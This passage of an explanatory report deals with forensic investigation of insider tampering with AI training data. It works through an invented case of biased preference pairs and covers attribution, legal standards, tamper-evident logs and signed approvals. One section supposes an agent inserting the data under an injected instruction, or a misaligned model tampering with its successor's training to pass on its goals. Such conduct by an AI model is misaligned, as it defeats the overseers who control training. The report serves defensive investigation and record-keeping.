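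A repeated fault can still be innocent. A faulty script makes the same mistake every night, and an engineer who has misunderstood a rule will break it every time, so investigators should count such repeats as a single piece of evidence. When something blocks an honest mistake, it usually stops or keeps failing in the same way, while a person pursuing a goal tries something else. The changes to the XZ backdoor after the crashes are therefore better evidence of intent than a second identical fault would have been.

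In the invented case, the investigators have found only one suspicious upload. They could search the filter logs for earlier rejected files that favored Northgate. If someone had submitted similar pairs, had them rejected, and then added them by a route that avoided the filters, it would be hard to believe that the upload was a misplaced customer file.

Jia Tan's good record shouldn't have reassured anyone much, because a patient insider would try to build one. But most people with a good record are simply good at their jobs, so a long history of useful work isn't suspicious either.

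### The objection that the numbers are invented

Anyone accused on the basis of these calculations could object that the investigators made up every input. That is true in the invented case and would be largely true in a real one, because published incidents can't show how common tampering is. Too few tamperers are known to estimate how many would make changes beyond what a ticket authorized. A figure like 96% can also make a guess look like a measurement, especially after someone copies it into a summary for the board.

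But investigators who don't write these guesses down still make them. One who says that the pairs are obviously deliberate has assumed that tampering isn't extremely rare and that honest mistakes seldom favor one firm. A colleague who says it must have been an accident has made different assumptions. If both write down their numbers, they can find out where they disagree.

In the invented case, leaving out the shared account lowers the probability of tampering only from 96% to 88%. The prior matters much more, since tampering is more likely than not only if the prior is above about 1 in 4,300. The possibility of a misplaced customer file matters most, because it can reduce the probability to 27%. The investigators should therefore search the customer files before they spend a week studying the account.

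They can also replace some of the guesses with counts. If 2 of the company's last 200 innocent data batches had contained hundreds of pairs beyond the ticket, that would support the assumed rate of 1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, the ratio would be 5 instead of 18, and the final probability would be 86%. The "if tampering" column will remain a matter of judgment, because nobody can count how insiders behave when they tamper successfully.

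Investigators can make that judgment more trustworthy by writing down the ratios before they open the suspect file, or by asking people who don't know which employees are involved to estimate them. They should also report a range. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want reports that neither overstate nor omit the uncertainty in a finding, but they say the field lacks agreed standards of evidence. In the invented case, investigators would report 96% if the clues are independent and the prior is 1 in 200, 46% if the prior is 1 in 5,000, and as little as 27% if one honest mistake could explain all the clues.

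Any of these figures would justify withdrawing the model and continuing the investigation, but not accusing anyone. Even if 96% were exactly right, about 1 in 23 such findings would be wrong, and the figure would be the same whichever employee had uploaded the pairs.

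## Tying a change to a person without blaming the wrong one

In the invented purchasing assistant case, six people know the password of the shared account that uploaded the 412 extra preference pairs. If the probability of tampering is 96% and no other evidence distinguishes the six, each has a 16% chance of being responsible, so an investigator who accused any one of them would have an 84% chance of being wrong. At the lower estimates of 46% and 27%, each person's chance of being responsible would be about 8% or 5%. These figures assume that nobody outside the group had obtained the password.

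To hold a person responsible for a change, investigators have to connect the changed file to an account, the account to a login session, the session to a person, and the person to knowledge of what the change would do. If each connection were 90% certain given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold would be only about 66% (0.9^4).

### From the file to a person's knowledge

A storage system usually records which account wrote a file and when. Names inside the file or its history are weaker evidence, because Git lets programmers type any name into the author field. The Linux backdoor of 2003 carried the name of a developer who apparently had nothing to do with it. Automated jobs can also hide the real source. In the invented case, the file of 10,012 pairs belongs to the account of the program that merged it, so the investigators have to check the smaller file to find the shared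 upload account.

A session record may include the device, the network address and the login method, which could distinguish six people who share a password. But some uploads involve no login. Programs often use an access token instead, a string of characters that works like a password and can stay valid for months. Anyone who copies the token from a script can upload files with it. A scheduled job may run under the account of an engineer who left the company a year ago, and anyone who can edit its script can make changes in her name.

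The invented upload came from a laptop that the company had issued to one of the six, a data engineer. The investigators assume that she would have used her own laptop 90% of the time, and that each of the other five had a 2% chance of using hers. If one of the six made the upload, the probability that she did is:

0.90 / (0.90 + 5 × 0.02) = 90%

The laptop doesn't change the 96% probability of tampering, because an innocent upload would also have come from somebody's laptop. The probability that the upload was tampering and she made it is therefore about 86% (0.96 × 0.90). If she often leaves the laptop unlocked in a shared office, and each colleague had a 10% chance of using it, that probability falls to 62%. A colleague who wanted her to take the blame would have chosen her laptop. The investigators should look for evidence that she was somewhere else, such as a door record from another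 building, as carefully as they look for evidence against her.

She may also have uploaded a file that someone sent her without knowing what it would do. If the chance of that is one in four, the probability that she knowingly tampered with the model falls from 86% to 65%. The investigators would want to know who wrote the pairs, whether she opened the file, and whether she tested the assistant's answers about Northgate afterward. Her private messages might also help, as the engineer's did in the Beijing case about the deleted training data.

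A reviewer's approval raises the same problem. Suppose the review software shows that one approver had the ticket open for 50 seconds and never opened the data file. She may have been careless, or she may have been an accomplice who already knew what was in the file. Investigators should check how she handled other batches. If she usually approves them in under a minute, the speed of this approval is no evidence that she was involved.

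### Changes written by AI agents

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The recorded author of such code might be the agent or the engineer who started the agent, and neither name shows why the agent wrote a particular line.

Suppose instead that an agent had added the 412 pairs to the approved batch. It might have misunderstood an ordinary request, or an engineer might have told it to include them. Or it might have followed an injected instruction, a command someone had planted in material the agent read, such as a note in the data folder. A human might then have approved the result knowing what it would do, or after reading only the agent's summary. The merged file would be identical in every case, so the company needs records of how the agent came to produce it.

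| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Who started the agent, whose permissions it used, and every instruction it received | Whether a person asked for the change |
| The full text the agent worked from, with the source of each passage | Whether an instruction came from the user or from something the agent read |
| The model version, settings, tool calls and their results, and messages from other agents | Whether the agent made the error or received bad information |
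| The exact change the agent proposed, and the exact change that was merged | Whether someone edited the agent's work afterward |
| What the approver opened, and when | Whether the approver saw the change or only a summary |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun discuss a forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw. The study sorts an agent's traces into context, configuration, execution, interaction with the model, and scheduling, and treats the variability of the model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. Investigators therefore can't rely on a single replay and should restart the agent from the saved text many times, with and without the suspicious note. If the agent adds the pairs in 45 of 50 runs with the note and in 1 of 50 without it, the note very probably caused the change. If the two rates are similar, the investigators should examine the user's request and the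 agent's other mistakes.

Finding an injected instruction doesn't clear the people involved, because an insider could plant a note containing the instruction and then blame the agent. Investigators have to trace the note to an account and a person, as they would any other file.

The agent could also be pursuing a goal of its own. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor to pass on its goals, though they judge that current models probably can't do this. One bad merge would be weak evidence of such tampering, since it could also be a mistake. Similar changes across sessions started by unrelated people would be better evidence that the model was responsible, unless someone had planted the same instruction in all of them.

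The approver may be the only human in the record, so she is easy to blame. She is responsible for approving a change she hadn't read, but not for introducing a bias she didn't know about.

### Executives who control the approvals

An executive can make an unapproved change look authorized. Suppose the head of data at the invented company is one of the six. Once he hears about the investigation, he could file a ticket for the 412 pairs and approve it himself, say that he had approved them in a meeting, or might even rewrite the rule on who may approve training data. Someone who examined the records a month later would find a complete set of approvals.

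A late ticket can be honest, like the one for the currency converter, but investigators should judge each change by the approvals and rules in force when the company deployed it. The copies they made on day 19 contain no ticket for the extra pairs, so a ticket that appears on day 21 can't have authorized them. The late ticket may still be evidence about whoever wrote it.

Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of concentrated power without accountability. They also note that junior researchers have hands-on access to data and weights, and that their work attracts less attention than an executive's.

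An executive who wanted to tamper with a model might ask a junior employee to do it. The account, session and laptop would all point to the employee, and an investigation that stopped there would miss the executive. When xAI blamed unapproved edits for Grok's behavior, nobody outside the company could check whether a manager had wanted them. Investigators should ask an apparent culprit who requested the change. They should also preserve that person's messages so that managers the messages might implicate can't delete them.

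### The Horizon scandal

Faults in accounting software led the British Post Office to blame hundreds of innocent people. From 1999, it used Fujitsu's Horizon system in branches run by subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch, the Post Office could demand that the subpostmaster cover it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for crimes such as theft. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that courts convicted more than 700 branch managers between 1999 and 2015, and puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at around 1,000.

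A group of subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability. The judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times and that the version in use until 2010 "was not remotely robust". The Post Office's own expert accepted strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts, and the judge found more.

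The Post Office blamed subpostmasters for shortfalls in their branches' accounts, but Fujitsu staff could alter or delete a branch's transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. The judge thought Fujitsu had probably used these powers about once a day over the system's lifetime. There were no logs of this access before 2009, and until 2015 the logs recorded only when users logged on and off, so neither side could later show what had happened in a particular branch.

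More detailed evidence existed, but the subpostmasters couldn't access it. Fujitsu held the only record of which keys someone had pressed in a branch, and the Post Office could request it. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for 42 days, later extended to 60. They couldn't record in Horizon that they disputed a figure and had to phone a helpline instead.

It was also impossible to calculate how often a complaint had turned out to be a bug, because Fujitsu hadn't kept full and accurate records and the judge found the codes its staff used to close incidents unreliable. The Post Office was therefore judging people's honesty without knowing how often the software was at fault, which it needed for comparison.

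English law also made the software hard to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected their accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this rule. From 2000, courts instead presumed that the computer had been working correctly, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If a defendant could show that the software might have been faulty, the other side had to prove that it had worked properly. But subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records to show a possible fault, and a shortfall alone looked like evidence of theft.

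Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the presumption was questionable from the start and needs urgent reform. In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether it was still suitable. Any new rule would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as an email. A login record could arguably belong in either group. An engineer accused of tampering with a model would want it treated as software-generated, since the case against her might depend on whether the logging software had worked.

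The Post Office also had opportunities to find the truth, and the judgment in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's documents describes one from 1 July 2016. After chief executive Paula Vennells read an article about a convicted subpostmaster and asked for a report on each of its points, a senior manager requested an urgent review, but later that day told the same people to "stand down". The Post Office blacked out the reason for stopping in the emails, and the judge could think of no justifiable one. That month the board approved a strategy paper that called the company's IT "not fit for purpose", while the Post Office's lawyers wrote that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches.

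The 2019 judgment didn't decide what caused the loss at any particular branch, or who at the Post Office knew about the bugs. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned dozens of convictions, holding that prosecutions based on Horizon had been an abuse of process.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the effect on people's lives as "disastrous". The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received a total of about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New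 action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The police are still investigating. Rowe reports that they are focusing on 15 suspects, and that the officer in charge expected to need until late 2027 or early 2028 to prepare the files for prosecutors.

An AI company that accuses an employee would control the evidence, much as Fujitsu and the Post Office did, and it might also prefer to conclude that the employee was dishonest rather than that its product was faulty. It should give the accused person a copy of the relevant logs and enough access for an independent expert to test them. If logs are missing, the company shouldn't assume they would have confirmed its suspicions.

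### How much proof each decision needs

The table compares the proof needed for a rollback with the usual standards for acting against a person. The legal rules vary by country.

| Decision | Usual standard | Position in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The company's own judgment of the risk | Justified by the measured bias, whoever caused it |
| Dismissal | In England, a genuine and reasonable belief in misconduct after a reasonable investigation; in most US states, often no reason is required | Premature until the investigators have checked the customer's files and heard the engineer's account |
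| Civil claim | More likely than not | Arguable at 65%, but not if the customer-file explanation holds |
| Prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt, including any intent the offense requires | Far too weak |

Precautions also need less proof than accusations. If more tampering would cost the company 50 times as much as closing the shared account for a week, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of more tampering is above 2%. The company can close the account for all six people without suggesting that any of them did wrong.

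Dismissal is risky because an employer's belief can be reasonable but wrong. In *Parr v Whitbread* (1990), an English appeal tribunal accepted the dismissal of four shop employees after a theft that any of them could have committed, because the employer couldn't find out who was responsible. If the invented company dismissed all six people on similar grounds, and only one had tampered with the model, it would punish five innocent employees.

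The engineer's lawyers would attack the assumptions behind the 65%, so a civil court wouldn't simply compare it with 50%. The 27% estimate, which allows for a misplaced customer file, would put the probability that she knowingly did it at only about 18%. The company would also have to prove its losses, and a finding of breach doesn't guarantee damages, as the ByteDance case showed.

For a prosecution, even 65% would mean that about one in three such defendants was innocent. Prosecutors would also need an offense that fits. Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but as far as they know, its use against employees who subvert models through legitimate access is "legally untested".

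The employee's permission to use the system makes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act harder to apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a license plate database hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database for his work. Another part of the act, which covers intentionally damaging a computer or its data without authorization, may fit tampering better. A court would still have to decide whether teaching a model to favor Northgate counts as damage when the model otherwise works normally.

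## Records to set up before anything goes wrong

In the invented purchasing assistant case, the investigators can't say who was responsible for the 412 extra pairs, mostly because of choices the company made long before. It let six people share a password, let a training job read a file nobody had approved, and kept no record of where the pairs came from. Each gap gives an insider an excuse that the investigators can't check. The table lists a minimum set of records that would help.

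| Record | Excuse it removes | Main cost | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change manifest, with the hash of the content each approver saw | "It was in the ticket" | Release software that writes the entries | The release team, with a copy in another department |
| Approvals signed with individual hardware keys | "Someone used my account" | Two keys per person, and slower approvals | Security staff who can't approve changes |
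| Tamper-evident log | "The log was lost" | Some engineering work, little storage | The company, with outside witnesses holding the hashes |
| Lineage record | "I don't know where that data came from" | Storage for data and checkpoints | A custodian who doesn't train models |
| Full sessions of AI agents that can change code or data | "The agent did it" | Storage, and a risk to privacy | The security team |
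| An unchanged version that keeps running | "The users changed, not the model" | Servers for a second version | The evaluation team |
| A register of honest faults and their causes | "Mistakes like this happen all the time" | Staff time | The team that reviews incidents |

The people who hold a record shouldn't be able to make the changes it covers, and no single executive should control all seven.

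A company that can keep only two of these records should probably start with the signed approvals and the log. Investigators can compile a manifest afterward, as they did in the invented case, but nobody can produce a genuine signature from last month. The register of faults takes little work and is easy to overlook, but with one, the investigators could have used a count instead of a guess about innocent data batches.

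### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log is a record in which later deletion or editing can be detected. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1) ∘ H(e_n))

Here *e_n* is the nth entry, *H* computes a hash, and ∘ joins two pieces of data. The log works in five steps:

1. The software writes a numbered entry for each event, with the time, the account, the action and the hash of any file involved.
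2. It hashes the entry, joins the result to the previous hash in the chain, and hashes them together.
3. Every hour, it sends the latest hash and entry number to outside witnesses, such as an audit firm and a large customer.
4. Each witness checks that the new hash continues the chain from the last one it received, then signs and stores it. For this check the witness needs only the hashes of the new entries, so it never reads the entries themselves.
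5. In an investigation, someone recomputes the whole chain and compares it with the witnesses' copies.

If someone edits entry 5,000, its hash changes, and so does every later hash in the chain. An administrator could hide the edit by recomputing those hashes, but witnesses who hold hourly hashes would catch any change to entries made before the last hourly hash. The witnesses should also compare hashes with each other, because a dishonest company could keep two logs and show them to different witnesses.

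Very large logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a chain. Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries then takes about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

The witnesses' hashes can prove that a deleted log once existed, but they can't restore it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterward, and this storage would suit the log too.

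The main weakness of any such log is that events can go unrecorded. An insider might copy a file by a route that isn't logged, or switch off the logging first. The logging software can add an entry every minute to confirm that it is running, so that a gap stands out. A stronger measure is to have training jobs reject any data file without a log entry, and servers reject any weights without one. An insider who avoids the log would then also have to defeat those checks to get the change to users.

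The log also preserves false entries. If an insider files a misleading ticket, the log will prove only that the ticket hasn't changed since it was filed.

### Approving the exact content

Two people should approve each important change, and their approval should apply to one exact version of the file. The release software computes the file's hash and shows both approvers the content. Each approver signs the hash with a personal key. The software then checks that both people are allowed to approve the change, that neither of them wrote it, and that they signed the same hash. If the author edits the file afterward, both must approve it again.

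In the invented case, the merged file of 10,012 pairs would have had an unsigned hash, so the training job would have stopped. An honest engineer would have learned of the mistake within minutes, while a malicious insider would have had to show the extra pairs to two colleagues to get the file signed.

Each person's key should be in a small hardware device that signs only after its owner enters a PIN and touches the device. The secret part of the key never leaves the device, so a colleague who learns a password still can't sign without taking the device and knowing the PIN. That could still happen, and malicious software on the approver's computer could display one file while submitting the hash of another. But an approver who says "someone used my account" is then making a much more specific claim, which investigators can test. Automated jobs and AI agents should have their own keys, and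 their signatures shouldn't count toward the two approvals.

Banerjee and Aarne also want someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. They want the log to state who approved the deployment, what tests preceded it and how the model is supposed to behave. The expected behavior is easy to leave out, but recording it in advance makes it harder for whoever made the change to claim later that a divergence was the intended improvement.

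If each of the invented company's 60 ticketed changes needed two approvers for 20 minutes each, the approvers would spend a total of 40 hours on reviews over 19 days. Tired reviewers skim, so the company might require two approvers only for changes to weights, training data, prompts, filters and graders, and one for everything else. The software should select the rule automatically based on which component changed, because an insider who could choose the category would choose the one with a single approver.

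Emergencies need a faster route. At night, one engineer should be able to switch off a faulty component or return it to an approved earlier version. Any other change should wait for a second person, who can sign from home. The software should automatically open a ticket and set a deadline for the full review, such as noon on the next working day. If nobody reviews the change by then, it should alert a senior manager and block further releases of that component. Undoing the change automatically would be risky because it might bring back the original fault.

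The reviewer should also check which earlier version the engineer chose, since xAI blamed outdated instructions for Grok's antisemitic replies. Counting emergency changes by team also helps, because a team that makes one every week either has unreliable software or is using them to avoid review.

### Keeping an unchanged version for comparison

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a few users first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic used small "canary" groups this way before its 2025 server faults, but its evaluations did not detect the decline in response quality. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on its live systems.

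A company should also keep a randomly chosen group of users on the approved version for several weeks. If Northgate cuts its prices, both versions should recommend it more often. If only the new version does, the cause is something the company changed.

The comparison needs far less data if the company looks only at the affected users. Suppose 6% of the invented assistant's supplier comparisons come from public bodies, and the new version raises Northgate's rate from 5% to 31% for them but leaves it at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate then rises to only about 6.6%. Detecting that increase with 80% power takes about 3,500 comparisons from each version, while detecting the increase among public bodies takes about 30 of their comparisons from each. The company wouldn't know in advance which users to check, so it should routinely split the results by type of customer and confirm any difference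 on new data.

The comparison group gets improvements late, but it must still receive urgent safety fixes. Each fix makes the group's version differ from the approved one, so the company has to record it in the manifest.

### User privacy and trade secrets

The conversation that produced a bad answer is often the most useful evidence about it, but it may also be the most private. The privacy controls that hindered Anthropic's engineers in 2025 applied especially to conversations that users hadn't reported as feedback. The company promised better tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy.

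A company can record which version produced an answer without storing the answer. For each response, the server could sign a short receipt with the time, the hash of the current manifest and a hash of the conversation. The server should mix a random number into the conversation's hash and give that number only to the customer, so that nobody else can confirm a guess at the text. A customer who saved the conversation could prove which version produced the answer. At 200 bytes each, receipts for a million answers a day would take up about 73 gigabytes a year. This would supply much of the model version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field lacks, though customers would still have to trust the server that signs the receipts.

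The company will still need some complete conversations. It could keep a small random sample for 30 days, encrypted so that only a security employee and a privacy employee acting together can open it. If the tamper-evident log contains only hashes of these conversations, the company can delete the text on schedule without breaking the log's hash chain.

Employees have privacy interests too. A record of how long each approver had a file open could help an investigation, but managers might use it to judge who works fastest. If they did, approvers would soon learn to leave files open while doing something else, and the record would be worthless.

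A company can help protect its trade secrets by giving an outsider only the hash of a training file until there's an investigation. But it has to agree beforehand on who may demand to see the file, or it could refuse to show it then.

### Blame-free review and misconduct

Detailed records can make people less honest. If an engineer expects her manager to use the log against her, she has a reason to repair her mistake quietly, and that repair will look like concealment to an investigator. Many software teams therefore hold blame-free reviews, which examine how an error got through the system rather than who made it. But a tamperer can attend the review, call the change a mistake and go back to work.

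American aviation handles a similar conflict by having one agency collect error reports and another penalize violations. Pilots report their own errors to NASA, which can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes.

An AI company could adopt a similar arrangement:

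- One team reviews incidents and has no role in discipline. Anyone who reports a mistake within two days isn't punished for it.
- A different team investigates misconduct. It starts only when there is specific evidence of concealment, such as an edited log, a false ticket or the use of someone else's key.
- Someone outside both teams decides whether that evidence is sufficient, and records the reasons.
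- The misconduct team can use the logs, but not what people said in the blame-free review.

Under these rules, an insider who tampers and quickly reports it as a mistake gains little, because the company can reverse the change and will still have the logs if evidence of concealment turns up later. The rules will sometimes protect a careless person who deserved a warning. That seems acceptable, because honest reports also add to the register of innocent faults.

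Keeping the two teams separate is hardest in a small company, where the same few people would staff both. Hiring an outside firm to handle misconduct cases would mostly solve this.

### A drill with harmless changes

A company won't know whether its records work until someone tries to use them. It could hold a drill in which a small team secretly makes harmless changes to the model and investigators try to trace them using the records. For example, one change might make the model use the word "roughly" more often when a user mentions an invented town. Some changes should have accurate tickets, some should do more than their tickets describe, and some should have no ticket. A few should imitate honest mistakes, so investigators can't assume every change was deliberate.

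Banerjee and Aarne propose a related exercise, in which government-led teams attack AI companies' infrastructure and specialist firms try to poison their models. They would run the poisoning attempts on isolated copies, which they admit is less realistic, because an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars of computing. The attackers would begin with full access and knowledge of the defenses, then lose these advantages in later rounds. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious examples to check that data filters still catch them, which a company could do every week.

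For a tracing drill, the organizers should likewise make training changes only to a copy of the model. They could make prompt and settings changes to a version that only staff use. Before the drill starts, they should write down every planned change and give a hash of the list to an outside witness. Otherwise a real tamperer could claim that their change was part of the drill.

The company should measure the share of changes that investigators traced to the right file, approval and person, and the median time each took. It should also count how often they named the wrong person. If they trace 18 of 20 changes, the true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, so one drill can't show that the records are adequate. Repeating the drill with one record withheld would show how much that record helps. The results will probably overstate how well investigators would do against a real insider,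 because employees who plant harmless changes for a drill have less reason to hide them well.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring such records, but mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. The hypothetical purchasing assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying a "substantial modification". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* describes this as an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance with the EU AI Act or alters its intended purpose. Article 12 doesn't require the log to show who approved the change. The only people logs must identify are those who verify the results of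 remote biometric identification, such as face recognition.

Some specialists interpret the Article 12 duty more broadly or think the usual logs are inadequate. Engineering guidance in aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* connects the article with unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, which would provide much of a lineage record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions miss many serious failures, because these come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. Such a log could show that a person approved an agent's change but not what they had seen.

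Article 18 requires companies to keep technical documents for ten years. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, these include records of changes approved by notified bodies, the outside organizations that certify some high-risk systems. These records link a change to an approval only where such a body is involved. The documents also cover the company's quality management system, which under Article 17 must include procedures for managing modifications, though the company designs those procedures itself. Article 19 requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would cover the 19 days in the invented case but not a bias that went unnoticed for a year.

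None of these four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company's record of changes could therefore determine whether the law applies to an older system.

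The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report most serious incidents within 15 days, a death within 10, and the most urgent cases within two. While it investigates, the company must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has informed the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it's unclear how much Article 73 requires of anyone before then.

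The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. For the most powerful ones, companies that sign it agree to protect their models against insiders and keep safety documentation for ten years.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, including by their own staff. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, but an unauthorized change to the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

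Neither these laws nor the code of practice requires a company to link every model change to an approval of its exact content. A developer could probably comply with all of them and still be unable to explain the 412 pairs.

### What outsiders can inspect

For the AI systems it supervises directly, the European Commission's AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations, and to retain the data and documents needed to check compliance. It can also inspect business premises and appoint independent auditors, according to the European Union's 2026 regulation. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it delays. But an order to retain data can't recover a log that the company never kept or has already deleted.

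AI companies also voluntarily committed in 2026 to admit embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) and to accept outside auditors. These commitments don't automatically give evaluators and auditors access to everything a tampering investigation would need. An evaluator who can only question the finished model would have little chance of finding a narrow secret loyalty. An auditor might check that an approval procedure exists without ever comparing a ticket with the approved file.

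The agreement should let outsiders choose changes at random and trace each one from the running model back to the signed approval and the training data. It should also let them interview staff without a manager present, keep their own copies of the log's hashes, and publish their findings. OpenAI had the right to redact the METR and Redwood researchers' report on the Hugging Face attack. Where a company has that right, the outsiders should at least be free to say how much it removed and whether the redactions affect their conclusions.
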